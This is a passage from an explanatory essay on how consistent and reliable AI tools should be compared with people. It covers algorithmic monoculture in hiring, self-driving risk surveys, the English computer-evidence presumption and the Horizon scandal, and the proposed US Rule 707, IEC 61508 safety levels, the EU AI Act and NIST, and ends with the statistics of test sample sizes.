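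If Cox is right, human explanations are less of an advantage than they seem. But a doctor who keeps contradicting herself can lose her job. A model can't be held responsible in this way, so the organisation that chose it has to be, and it needs to be able to find out what went wrong. It can record each request, the model version and the random seed, then use a repeatable set-up to reproduce the answer. The tool can still give different people different answers, as long as an investigator can recreate each one.

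### The charge of a double standard

Some people think it is unfair to demand more consistency from AI than from people. McNeilly, who teaches at a business school, objects in *Stop Complaining AI Isn't Perfect* that people treat an AI's mistake as proof that it can't be trusted, but excuse a colleague's mistake because everyone is human. He accepts that it makes sense to expect perfection from calculators and ordinary programs, but thinks it doesn't for systems that work by probabilities. He proposes comparing AI with the "Best Available Human Option", the person someone could realistically turn to with the time and money they have.

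His own example is a dispute among neighbours about how to share the cost of repaving a road. A lawyer would have charged about as much as he stood to pay for the paving, so he asked an AI. Even a somewhat erratic answer could be worth having, because the realistic alternative was no legal advice.

The comparison is less helpful to an organisation that chooses a tool for thousands of people. An insurer can hire better staff, train them or pay for second opinions, so it partly decides how good its best available option is. For tasks with a written rule, it could also use ordinary software, which McNeilly's test leaves out.

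Holding people and machines to different standards can be fair because they differ in how much effort consistency takes and in how many people one fault can affect. But McNeilly is right that these differences don't justify demanding perfection. A patient with no doctor within reach gains nothing if her clinic rejects a useful tool because it sometimes changes its answer.

### How much safer than a human driver

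Self-driving cars are a good test of how much more people demand of machines than of humans, because deaths are easy to count. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people about different levels of traffic risk. MacTech (2018) reports that they were a convenience sample of residents of Tianjin, China. Half, chosen at random, judged risks from human drivers, and the rest judged risks from self-driving vehicles. The survey gave each risk as a death rate, such as one death per a certain number of kilometres driven, and people could answer "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept".

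The researchers concluded that self-driving vehicles would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers for people to tolerate the risk. They derived this figure by comparing how readily the two groups of respondents accepted risks of different sizes, not by asking anyone to name it.

The researchers drew three standards from the results (Insurance Journal, 2018). If human drivers caused 1,000 deaths, self-driving vehicles that caused more than 1,000 for the same amount of driving would be unacceptable. The risk would be tolerable at 200 to 250 deaths and broadly acceptable at about 10, which is similar to the risk of travelling by train or airliner.

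A convenience sample from one city can't show what people everywhere want, and one of the researchers says in *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?* that a single survey isn't conclusive. But later studies in China and South Korea also found a figure of four to five times.

The difficult policy question is whether to allow vehicles that are safer than people but not four times as safe. Suppose human drivers cause 1,000 deaths a year, and vehicles that are twice as safe could replace them all today. If a government waits five years for a model that is four times as safe, it allows about 2,500 deaths that the earlier vehicles would have prevented.

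Still, a driver who wants more than average safety isn't necessarily mistaken. Suppose drunk and reckless drivers do 10% of the driving and cause half of the deaths. The other drivers do 90% of the driving and cause the other half, so they are 1.8 times as safe as the average. A careful driver who switched to a vehicle only 1.5 times as safe as the average would pose more risk to others. Her own good driving would justify asking for a vehicle 1.8 times as safe as the average, but not one four or five times as safe.

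Doubts about the evidence could explain some of the rest. In the later studies, people were less willing to accept the risk from a self-driving vehicle than from a human-driven one described as having the same safety record, mainly because they trusted it less. A self-driving vehicle may be more dangerous than a short record suggests, and one faulty update could affect a whole fleet. Demanding a large margin is reasonable while those doubts last, but it becomes harder to defend as the evidence improves.

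These surveys are about safety, so they don't show how much consistency people want. A car that always brakes half a second too late, for example, is consistent but unsafe.

### Ten employers with one model

Extra consistency can do harm when many organisations use the same tool. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision by one employer doesn't usually wrong an applicant, unless it also does something like break a promise or discriminate by race. A manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is being foolish, but the people he turns away can apply elsewhere. If every employer uses a program with the same preference, those people will be turned away everywhere. Creel and Hellman think that shutting someone out of so many opportunities requires a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks.

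Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, and 1,000 good applicants apply to all ten.

| Result for 1,000 good applicants | Ten independent judgements | One shared, consistent model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections in total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People whom nobody rejects | 349 | 900 |
| People whom some employers reject | 651 | 0 |
| People whom all ten reject | Almost certainly 0 | 100 |

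If the employers' errors are independent, an applicant's chance of being wrongly rejected by all ten is 0.1¹⁰, or one in 10 billion, compared with 10% if they share a model. Each employer is as accurate as before, so none could discover the problem by checking its own error rate. The shared model benefits 900 of the 1,000 applicants, who get no wrong rejections, but every employer wrongly rejects the other 100.

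The result depends on the model being consistent as well as shared. Tool A from the earlier example could make errors on any question, so if each of the ten employers ran it separately, almost nobody would be wrongly rejected by all of them. Making the tool more consistent, by fixing its random draws for all ten employers, would create the harm, because it would then reject the same 100 or so people everywhere, as tool B would.

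### Different models with the same blind spots

Employers can't necessarily avoid this by buying from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

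The researchers then simulated firms that used language models to score CVs and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms each chose a quarter of applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews (0.75²⁰). When 20 firms used 20 different models, about 20% got none. Some of those people may have been unsuited to the job, so these rejections were not necessarily all mistakes.

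Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, looked for the stage of training at which models start to agree. They tested ten mid-sized open models, each in a base version trained only to predict text and a finished version trained further to be useful as an assistant. Each model repeatedly chose between two job applicants, presented in both orders. The researchers counted an applicant as shut out if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time.

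The base models all rejected the same 5.6% of applicants, and the finished models all rejected the same 17.3%. If each model had a 50% chance of rejecting each applicant, independently of the others, the figure would have been about 1%. Most of the increase from 5.6% to 17.3% seems to have come from the finished models agreeing about who was better qualified, which is what an employer wants.

But the researchers also gave otherwise identical applicants different names and graduation dates, and the finished models shut out 20.1% of the older applicants and 14.5% of the younger ones. Qualifications can't explain that gap. Checking one model at a time would reveal that model's bias against older applicants, but not how often the others reject the same people.

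### When the number of jobs is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan reply that the ten-employer example assumes each employer hires everyone who passes a fixed test, so independent errors get more people hired only because the employers have more jobs to give. If there are 100 applicants for 90 jobs, ten people will be left without one however the employers choose. When firms take turns hiring from a shared ranking, the runner-up at the first firm is the top remaining candidate at the second, so one rejection doesn't lead to rejection everywhere.

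Sharing a model can still change who is left out. Hedden and Raghavan accept that the people left out could be a particular group if every available algorithm is extremely biased. They also show that separate algorithms can leave out a group that none of them ranks last.

Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with 60 applicants and 30 firms, each with one vacancy. When all the firms used the same model, the people who were hired got jobs they ranked higher, because those who received offers often had several to choose from. But sending 30 applications instead of one only about doubled an applicant's chance of a job, compared with a roughly sevenfold increase when firms ranked applicants at random.

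This reply limits what the example shows about jobs, university places and organ transplants, but not about decisions without a fixed number of places. One patient's correct diagnosis doesn't prevent another's. If ten clinics rely on the same model and it misses a patient's cancer, she can visit all ten and get the same wrong answer, and nobody else benefits. The ten-employer arithmetic applies in full here. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice for later research. They give film awards as a case in which a shared ranking would exclude more people, because one actor can win them all.

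### A better algorithm that leads to worse hiring

Employers can also be worse off when they all use the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than their own judgement. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for two firms that each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can use its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate one available to both.

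Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. Each firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the shared algorithm does so 60% of the time. In one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan analyse, where larger departures from the true order are less likely, the average values of the people hired are:

| Rankings in use | Firm X's hire | Firm Y's hire |
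|---|---|---|
| Both firms use their own | 6.21 | 6.21 |
| X uses the algorithm, Y its own | 6.41 | 6.14 |
| Both use the algorithm | 6.19 | 6.19 |

Firm X gets a better hire on average by using the algorithm, whatever firm Y does, and the same is true for Y. So both use it, and both end up slightly worse off than if neither had. When they share a ranking, the second firm to hire has to take the next name on a list that may be wrong. With its own ranking, it would judge the remaining candidates afresh and might notice a good one the first firm had missed.

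The loss in this example is only about 0.2%, while in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples it is about 4%. There is no loss under some assumptions about ranking errors, or if the shared algorithm is much more accurate than the firms' own rankings. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) studies a related hiring market and concludes that sharing advice doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. The harm to people who are wrongly rejected is therefore a stronger objection to shared errors than the effect on the average quality of the people hired.

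Hedden and Raghavan suggest keeping a shared system but building it from many separate judgements. In their simulations, firms made the best hires when they used one ranking that averaged every firm's estimates. Separate rankings did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm was further behind. But they doubt this is always practical, because someone would still have to collect the separate judgements.

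### Allocating by lottery

Deliberate randomness can also stop the same people from always losing. Creel and Hellman suggest randomly choosing a model for each decision from several that perform about equally well. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) go further and propose weighted lotteries, in which people with stronger claims have better chances.

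The philosopher John Broome argues that fairness requires respecting everyone's claim to a scarce good, even if some will get nothing. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and one has a 51% chance of surviving with it and the other 49%. If the hospital always gives it to the first, the second has no chance of getting it because of a tiny difference that may not be real. A lottery would recognise both claims by giving each patient a chance at the kidney.

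The case for a lottery is much weaker when one patient has a 99% chance of survival and the other 1%. Jain and colleagues therefore consider a partial lottery that applies only near the borderline. They tested it on Swiss data about unemployed people, using a model that predicted who would stay out of work for at least a year. If a support programme had places for 25% of people, the usual method would give them to the 25% with the highest predicted risk. The partial lottery gave half of the places to the top 12.5% and drew the rest at random from the next 25%. The share of places that went to people who stayed unemployed fell by only about 0.8%.

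Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness requires lotteries when claims are unequal, since it might just require giving the good to whoever has the strongest claim. They also point out that randomness doesn't always bring the result closer to the ideal. If two people ought to have chances of 90% and 10%, giving the good to the first person for certain is closer to those chances than tossing a coin.

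Human inconsistency and a chatbot's random variation are not substitutes for a well-designed lottery. Jain and colleagues note that although human judgements vary, social prejudices can still concentrate bad outcomes on the same groups. A language model's random draws aren't weighted by the strength of each person's claim, and someone who can keep asking until the answer is yes has an advantage over someone who asks once.

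Jain and colleagues also exclude criminal justice. Defendants aren't competing for a limited number of acquittals, so a court should judge each on the evidence and not by chance. The same reasoning applies to a medical diagnosis or to a benefit that everyone who qualifies can receive.

### Three possible bars

"More consistent than people" could mean more consistent than the typical person who does the job, the best person available, or anyone at all. An organisation needs to choose one of these standards for accuracy as well as for consistency, because a tool that repeats the same mistakes could pass a test of consistency alone.

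It is reasonable to compare a tool with the typical person when experts often differ on the judgement and a professional will review the result, as with a first reading of a biopsy or a provisional mark for an essay. This standard can be low. Pathologists repeated their diagnoses of difficult skin biopsies only 67% of the time, so a tool that managed 70% on the same slides would have met it. Such a tool could be useful to a pathologist who makes the final diagnosis, but its result alone would be a poor basis for surgery.

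The best available person is a better comparison when a tool will replace someone's advice. The same tool might be good enough for a rural clinic at night but not for a teaching hospital with three specialists on duty. The standard can also be lower than that of a typical professional, as it was in McNeilly's road dispute. An organisation that could afford a better service shouldn't use this as an excuse to compare its tool with an overworked employee.

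It is reasonable to require automated systems to be more consistent than any person at tasks with a written rule, such as calculating pay, adding up a risk score or checking whether someone is old enough for a pension. Ordinary software already meets this requirement, so a language model that does the same job less consistently is a step backwards.

A very high standard also makes sense where a single failure could kill many people. McNeilly makes an exception for air safety and nuclear power, where he expects to need several layers of checks. Those layers work best if their errors are independent. Two checks that each miss 10% of faults will together miss 1% if they fail independently, but 10% if both rely on the same model and it makes the same mistakes each time.

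### Where variation is welcome

None of these standards suits creative work, where a tool can produce a good result every time and still disappoint its users. If 100 novelists ask for a plot and all get the same excellent one, few will want to use it. Kim and colleagues cite research in which different language models' answers to creative tasks were much more alike than different people's, so switching models may not help much.

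Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to limit this sameness, because people who use AI to write or design must balance quality against standing out from their rivals. An advertising agency therefore has a reason to ask for many versions and reject the obvious ones. It may still want strict consistency in other respects, for example when it asks for ten different tunes for a radio advert, all exactly 30 seconds long.

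## What existing laws and safety standards ask of computers

English criminal courts are in one respect more lenient with computers than with people. They presume that a computer was working correctly unless somebody produces evidence that it wasn't, whereas a human witness must take an oath or affirm, then answer the other side's questions.

### The presumption that the computer was working

The law used to be stricter. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone relying on a computer's record had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the record. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing the section without replacing it. Parliament repealed it in a 1999 Act, and the presumption that computers work properly has applied since 2000. In *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal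 proceedings* (2025), the Ministry of Justice summarises this presumption as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise.

If a defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it was working. Showing a possible fault is difficult because the records of a system's faults usually belong to the organisation that runs it.

The best-known cases involve Horizon, accounting software that the Post Office introduced in 1999. It showed false shortfalls in branch accounts, and prosecutors accused the sub-postmasters, who ran the branches, of taking the money. Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 of them of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015. An Act of Parliament quashed the convictions in bulk in May 2024.

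The Post Office brought many of these prosecutions itself. According to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, the Post Office had argued for the change in the law, which then freed it from having to prove that Horizon worked. Sub-postmasters who blamed the software couldn't show that it was at fault.

It is less clear how much the presumption contributed. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, on the website Post Office Scandal, reports no known sub-postmaster's case in which anybody quoted it. The presumption may still have had an effect, because a prosecutor doesn't need to quote it when nobody can produce evidence against it. Convictions rose from about 8 a year in the 11 years before 1999 to more than 50 a year afterwards, but Horizon and the presumption arrived within months of each other, so we can't tell from the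 rise which mattered more.

The old rule, section 69, might not have protected the sub-postmasters either. In a 1993 shoplifting case, the House of Lords allowed a store detective to vouch for the tills' computer. A Post Office employee who had seen Horizon working normally could have done the same in good faith. The Post Office also prosecuted people in the 1990s, while section 69 was still in force, using figures from an earlier program called Capture. In March 2026 the first of those cases was on its way to the Court of Appeal and the Post Office was opposing the appeal, according to Lord Beamish's speech to the House of Lords in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

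Whether the computer was "working" matters even less for a language model, because a model can give a wrong answer through an unlucky random draw without any malfunction. A court could be certain that every chip and line of code had worked as intended and still not know whether the answer was right.

### Attempts at reform

Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence about the presumption. It suggested that any reform should cover evidence generated by software, including AI, but not evidence that a device only records, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readouts. The two kinds of evidence are hard to separate, because even a breathalyser calculates an alcohol level from a sensor's signal.

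Baroness Chakrabarti tried twice in the House of Lords to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. Her February 2026 amendment would have required prosecutors to reasonably demonstrate that the relevant hardware and software were reliable, according to Parallel Parliament. Her narrower March version would have abolished the presumption but still admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. For other computer evidence, the court would have had to be reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

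She withdrew the amendment. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the sub-postmasters, said he had left a meeting with the minister believing that she wanted to deal with the problem through court rules instead. He also described a letter from the minister about other countries. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory procedure for authenticating evidence. He pointed out that criminal courts in those countries still functioned.

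The judges and lawyers who write the court rules were worried about requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. The minutes of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences". This is a good objection to restoring section 69, since computer evidence now appears in so many prosecutions, including those for driving offences. It is a weaker objection to Chakrabarti's March amendment, which required proof only when there was something to dispute.

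In May, the committee approved some rule changes for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. The changes were meant to help people comply with existing law on hearsay and on machine evidence that depends on information from a person. But *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on 5 October, did not change the parts on hearsay and expert evidence.

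Court rules probably couldn't abolish the presumption. At the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026*, members agreed that their rules can't decide whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law, which judges develop through their decisions. The presumption is also part of the common law, so it survived the October changes. It still contains no numerical standard, required test or comparison with a human.

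### An American rule that treats AI like an expert

In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party calling an expert witness to show that the testimony is more likely than not based on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The rule also covers an expert who used AI to reach a conclusion. It doesn't clearly apply when a party offers the AI's output without an expert, for example through a technician who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program and doesn't know how it works.

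The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) proposed Rule 707 for computer output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. The party offering the output would have to meet the same four requirements as for a human expert. In the latest draft, this would ordinarily mean calling an expert to explain how the system produced the result. In exceptional cases, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate, though the committee hasn't defined "low".

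Rule 707 would therefore set a process rather than a numerical threshold, and unusually, it would take its standard directly from the one for people. Under a draft note to the rule, courts would also be expected to consider whether the output "can be reproduced or audited", which the text of Rule 702 doesn't require of a human expert. The fingerprint examiners who repeated about 90% of their decisions could testify without first being retested on the same prints.

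The note also suggests that opposing lawyers might discredit an AI's conclusion by pointing to its earlier inconsistent answers, as they do with people. This would be easy with a language model, since a lawyer could ask it the same question 20 times. But a jury might need help telling a change in wording from a change in conclusion.

The rule is still a draft. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it, with the Department of Justice against, and the public could comment until February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant because existing rules already cover complicated computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were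 already using AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to send the rule forward. It planned to have technical experts examine a revised version in the autumn, and that version would need another round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that the rule could not take effect for more than three years, while Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Ontario may move faster, as its Civil Rules Committee expected to have the text of its own rules on AI-generated evidence in November 2026, according to Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026).

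### Failure rates in safety engineering

The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that protect people from danger, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a numerical range for how often the system may fail dangerously.

The figures limit a system's chance of failing. If the system has to act no more than once a year, the limit applies each time someone needs it, and if it acts more often or runs continuously, the limit applies per hour.

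| Level | Chance of dangerous failure per demand | Chance of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The two columns are about equally strict for a system that has to act once a year, although their figures look very different. A year has 8,760 hours, so a chance of 1 in 100 million per hour adds up to about 1 in 11,400 per year, close to the 1 in 10,000 in the middle column. Anyone who quotes a SIL figure without saying which column it comes from could be wrong by a factor of about 10,000.

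Engineers choose the level by working backwards from how often the harm would be tolerable. Suppose the pressure in a tank would rise dangerously once every 10 years, and the owner will tolerate an explosion only once in 50,000 years. The shutdown system can then fail no more than once in 5,000 demands, which falls within SIL 3. This calculation doesn't consider how well an operator could do the same job. In similar calculations, engineers commonly assume that a trained operator will fail to respond correctly to an alarm about one time in ten, so even SIL 1 requires the machine to be more reliable than the operator.

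American and European regulators set a stricter target for aviation. They expect a failure that would destroy a large airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They also don't allow any single failure to cause such a disaster, however unlikely that failure is. Rabanser and colleagues cite the one-in-a-billion target as an example of how safety engineers limit the worst outcomes instead of averaging them with the rest.

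The one-in-a-billion limit comes from the safety record of earlier aircraft. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one in 10 million hours. Regulators didn't want new designs to be worse. They guessed that an airliner might have about 100 different ways to fail catastrophically, so they allowed each one a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion hours. They were comparing new aircraft with older ones, not with pilots.

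These probabilities don't apply to software in the same way. A worn valve fails at a rate that engineers can estimate from thousands of similar valves, but a bug is there from the start and causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise. For software, both fields mainly prescribe a process. IEC 61508 lists recommended techniques for each level, and its 2010 edition marks the use of AI to correct faults as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. In aviation, the DO-178C standard requires the most critical software to meet 71 objectives for planning, testing and review.

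Aviation regulators rely on people being able to trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, not on a demonstration that the software fails only once in a billion hours. Nobody can trace requirements this way through the billions of learned numbers in a language model, so it would be wrong to say that language models should simply match aviation software.

### A law that names the human

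Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does compare machines with people. It requires ministers to write safety principles designed to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which is a higher standard than the average driver. In the earlier example, where drunk and reckless drivers caused half of the deaths, a self-driving vehicle would have to be 1.8 times as safe as the average driver to meet this standard.

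The Act does not specify an acceptable number of deaths or crashes, so regulators still have to decide how safe a careful and competent driver is. It also covers safety rather than consistency, although a car that failed to brake for pedestrians one day in ten would be very unlikely to count as competent.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a legal requirement for consistent AI. Article 15 applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many that screen job applicants, mark exams or decide who is eligible for public benefits. Developers must design these systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to "perform consistently in those respects" throughout their lifecycle.

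This requires a steady level of performance, but the answers don't have to be the same every time. Tool A from the earlier example had a 90% chance of being right on every question. If 90% were appropriate for its job and it stayed at 90% for years, it would seem to meet the requirement even though its answers varied from run to run. A tool that always gave the same answer to the same question, but whose accuracy dropped from 90% to 80% after an update, would not seem to meet it.

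Another part of the article is closer to the everyday meaning of consistency. It requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. A regulator could argue that this covers a benefits tool that approves an application on one run and refuses the same application on another. The argument might not succeed, because "resilient" suggests coping with inconsistencies, not necessarily removing them.

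Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy. Developers must state the system's accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use, so buyers can compare products. The appropriate level of accuracy depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art in AI, so each system is judged mainly against other AI systems. If the best available tools were all less consistent than a trained clerk, Article 15 alone wouldn't require anything better.

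Article 15 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk uses on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act and postponed it to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The EU delayed it partly because the technical standards meant to make phrases like "appropriate level" testable weren't ready.

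Companies can still be liable under ordinary law. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after its chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) says the case established that organisations are legally responsible for what their agents tell people. That slightly overstates a small-claims decision that doesn't bind other courts, though the principle is unsurprising. The duty of reasonable care didn't include a required error rate, and it would have been much the same if an employee had given the wrong advice.

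### NIST and the missing standard for agents

The American framework, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023), is voluntary. It adopts the engineers' definition of reliability as performance without failure, and treats reliability as a goal for the whole life of a system. Organisations that follow the framework should show that a system is valid and reliable before they use it, and document the conditions their evidence doesn't cover. They choose the tests and the pass mark themselves.

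NIST also recognises that organisations need some baseline for comparison when AI supports or replaces human decisions. It warns that such baselines are hard to standardise because AI systems do different tasks from people and do the same tasks differently. This is a fair description of the problem, but it leaves each organisation to work out its own baseline.

Newer documents haven't filled the gap. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report from 2024, covers the use of AI in safety systems, but reports of this kind give guidance and don't set requirements. NIST's 2026 draft on benchmark testing, AI 800-2, covers how to run and report tests of language models but doesn't set a passing score. In March 2026 the Princeton researchers told NIST that the field still had no agreed way to measure an agent's reliability beyond its accuracy. They asked it to develop standard tests and guidance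 for different uses, much as safety integrity levels depend on how much harm a failure could do.

They also argued that an agent whose work a person checks may need only moderate reliability, but one that operates critical infrastructure by itself will probably need to succeed between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time. That allows between one failure in 1,000 tasks and one in 100,000. In the "per demand" column, this range would run from the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3 to the strictest end of SIL 4.

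The comparison is rough because IEC 61508 counts only dangerous failures, while the Princeton range covers failures in general. An agent that fails one task in 100 by stopping and calling an engineer could be safer than one that fails one in 1,000 by opening the wrong valve.

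## What a reliability standard for an AI tool would have to show

No law or technical standard gives a pass mark for an AI tool that assesses insurance claims, so an insurer that wants to depend on one has to set its own. In August 2026 NIST published a draft method for designing tests around an organisation's own needs, as the American standards body ANSI reported in *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Whatever method the insurer follows, it needs seven kinds of evidence:

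1. a description of the task and the conditions in which the tool will do it
2. the accuracy and consistency of experts on the same cases, some of which they judge twice
3. repeated runs of the tool on the same cases
4. reworded versions of those cases
5. the severity of the tool's failures as well as their number
6. whether the tool's confidence tracks how often it is right
7. new results after every update

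### The task and the human baseline

A test result applies only to work like that in the test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and that nobody knows how to convert one user's results into another's. The test cases must therefore be a fair sample of the tool's future work. An insurer, for example, should draw them at random from its own claims and say which claims the tool will never handle, such as those above a certain value.

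NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) separates a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. An insurer needs the second figure, because its future claims won't be in the test. That figure has a larger margin of error, since another random sample of claims could have been easier or harder.

Experts should judge the same cases with the same information, and judge some of them again later without knowing which. Without this comparison, an insurer that finds its tool changes 3% of its decisions can't tell whether its staff would be more consistent. Guessing is risky, since the executives in the insurance audit greatly underestimated how much their underwriters differed.

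The correct answers have to come from people other than the adjusters, such as a panel of senior staff who discuss each case. If the insurer used its adjusters' own decisions as the correct answers, the adjusters would score 100% by definition, and the tool would be marked wrong whenever it corrected one of their mistakes.

### Repeated runs, rewordings and faults

Repeated runs show whether a tool fails on the same cases every time or on different ones. In an example from NIST, a group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of questions, one about small tables of data and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. The models' results varied less when a table question was repeated than when an argument question was, but they differed more from one table question to another. Their failures on the tables were therefore more like those of tool B, which always failed on the same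 questions, and their failures on the arguments were more like those of tool A, which could fail on any question.

To test a tool on reworded inputs, someone should check that each new version still means the same as the original, then count the cases in which the tool's decision changes, rather than compare average scores.

Testers should also check how the tool behaves when software it depends on fails. Rabanser and colleagues gave their agents software that was set to return errors 20% of the time. An agent should respond to an error by trying again or reporting that a source was unavailable. If an insurer's tool instead treated a failed search as one that found nothing, it could refuse a claim because the policy database was down.

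### How many cases a test needs

If a tool fails in a proportion p of cases, its chance of getting through n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually want 95% confidence, so they look for the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time. When n is more than about 30, this is close to:

upper bound on the failure rate = 3 / n

With no failures in 300 cases, the upper bound on a tool's failure rate is 1%, since a tool that failed 1% of the time would have only a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of showing none. With no failures in 3,000 cases, the upper bound is 0.1%. Drug researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that researchers should also ask how thoroughly anyone looked for the side effect. The same question applies to an AI tool's mistakes.

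One failure in 300 cases raises the bound to about 1.6%. To support a limit of 1%, a tester would need about 475 cases if one fails, or about 630 if two fail.

Small tests can also fail good tools. Suppose a tool's true failure rate is 0.25%, a quarter of the 1% limit. It has only a 47% chance of completing 300 cases without a failure. A test with 1,200 cases can allow up to six failures and still support the claim that the failure rate is below 1%. The same tool would pass that test 97% of the time.

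The usual formula for a margin of error doesn't work well when a tool is tested on few cases. With no failures in 50 cases, it gives a margin of zero, as if the tool could never fail. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against relying on it with fewer than a few hundred cases.

A test with no failures is much weaker evidence about rare failures than about common ones. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers a safety test in which 520 prompts produced no harmful answers. That result favours a harm rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by about 14 to 1. But it favours 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1, which should hardly change anyone's mind.

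### Why five runs of one case are not five cases

Running an AI tool repeatedly on the same insurance claims provides little evidence about how it will handle other claims, because a tool that handles a claim correctly once will probably do so again. An insurer that tried to save money by running 60 claims five times each would therefore be wrong to count 300 clean results.

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models the same 99 programming problems five times each. On average, a model got the same result, pass or fail, in all five runs on 79.7% of the problems. Treating every run as a separate case made the margin of error for new problems about half as wide as it should have been.

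The value of repeated runs depends on ρ, the correlation between runs of the same case. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always give the same result:

number of independent cases that N runs are worth = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Zhou and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.744, so five runs were worth 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.744), or about 1.26, independent cases. At that rate, the insurer's 300 runs are worth about 75 independent cases and support an upper bound of 4%, not 1%. The cautious choice is to count only the 60 claims, which gives 5%. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) similarly reports that when models rated the same items ten times, the ten ratings were worth between one and two independent ones.

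For the median model in Zhou and colleagues' study, even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the margin by only 14%. They tested only one kind of task at one fairly low temperature, and repetition would help more with a tool that varies more. Two or three runs per case were enough to estimate how much the models varied, so a tester with money left should usually spend it on new cases.

Rewordings of one claim are related in the same way. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains how to widen the margin of error for groups of related questions. If the results in a group always match, the whole group counts as one case.

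### Severity and confidence

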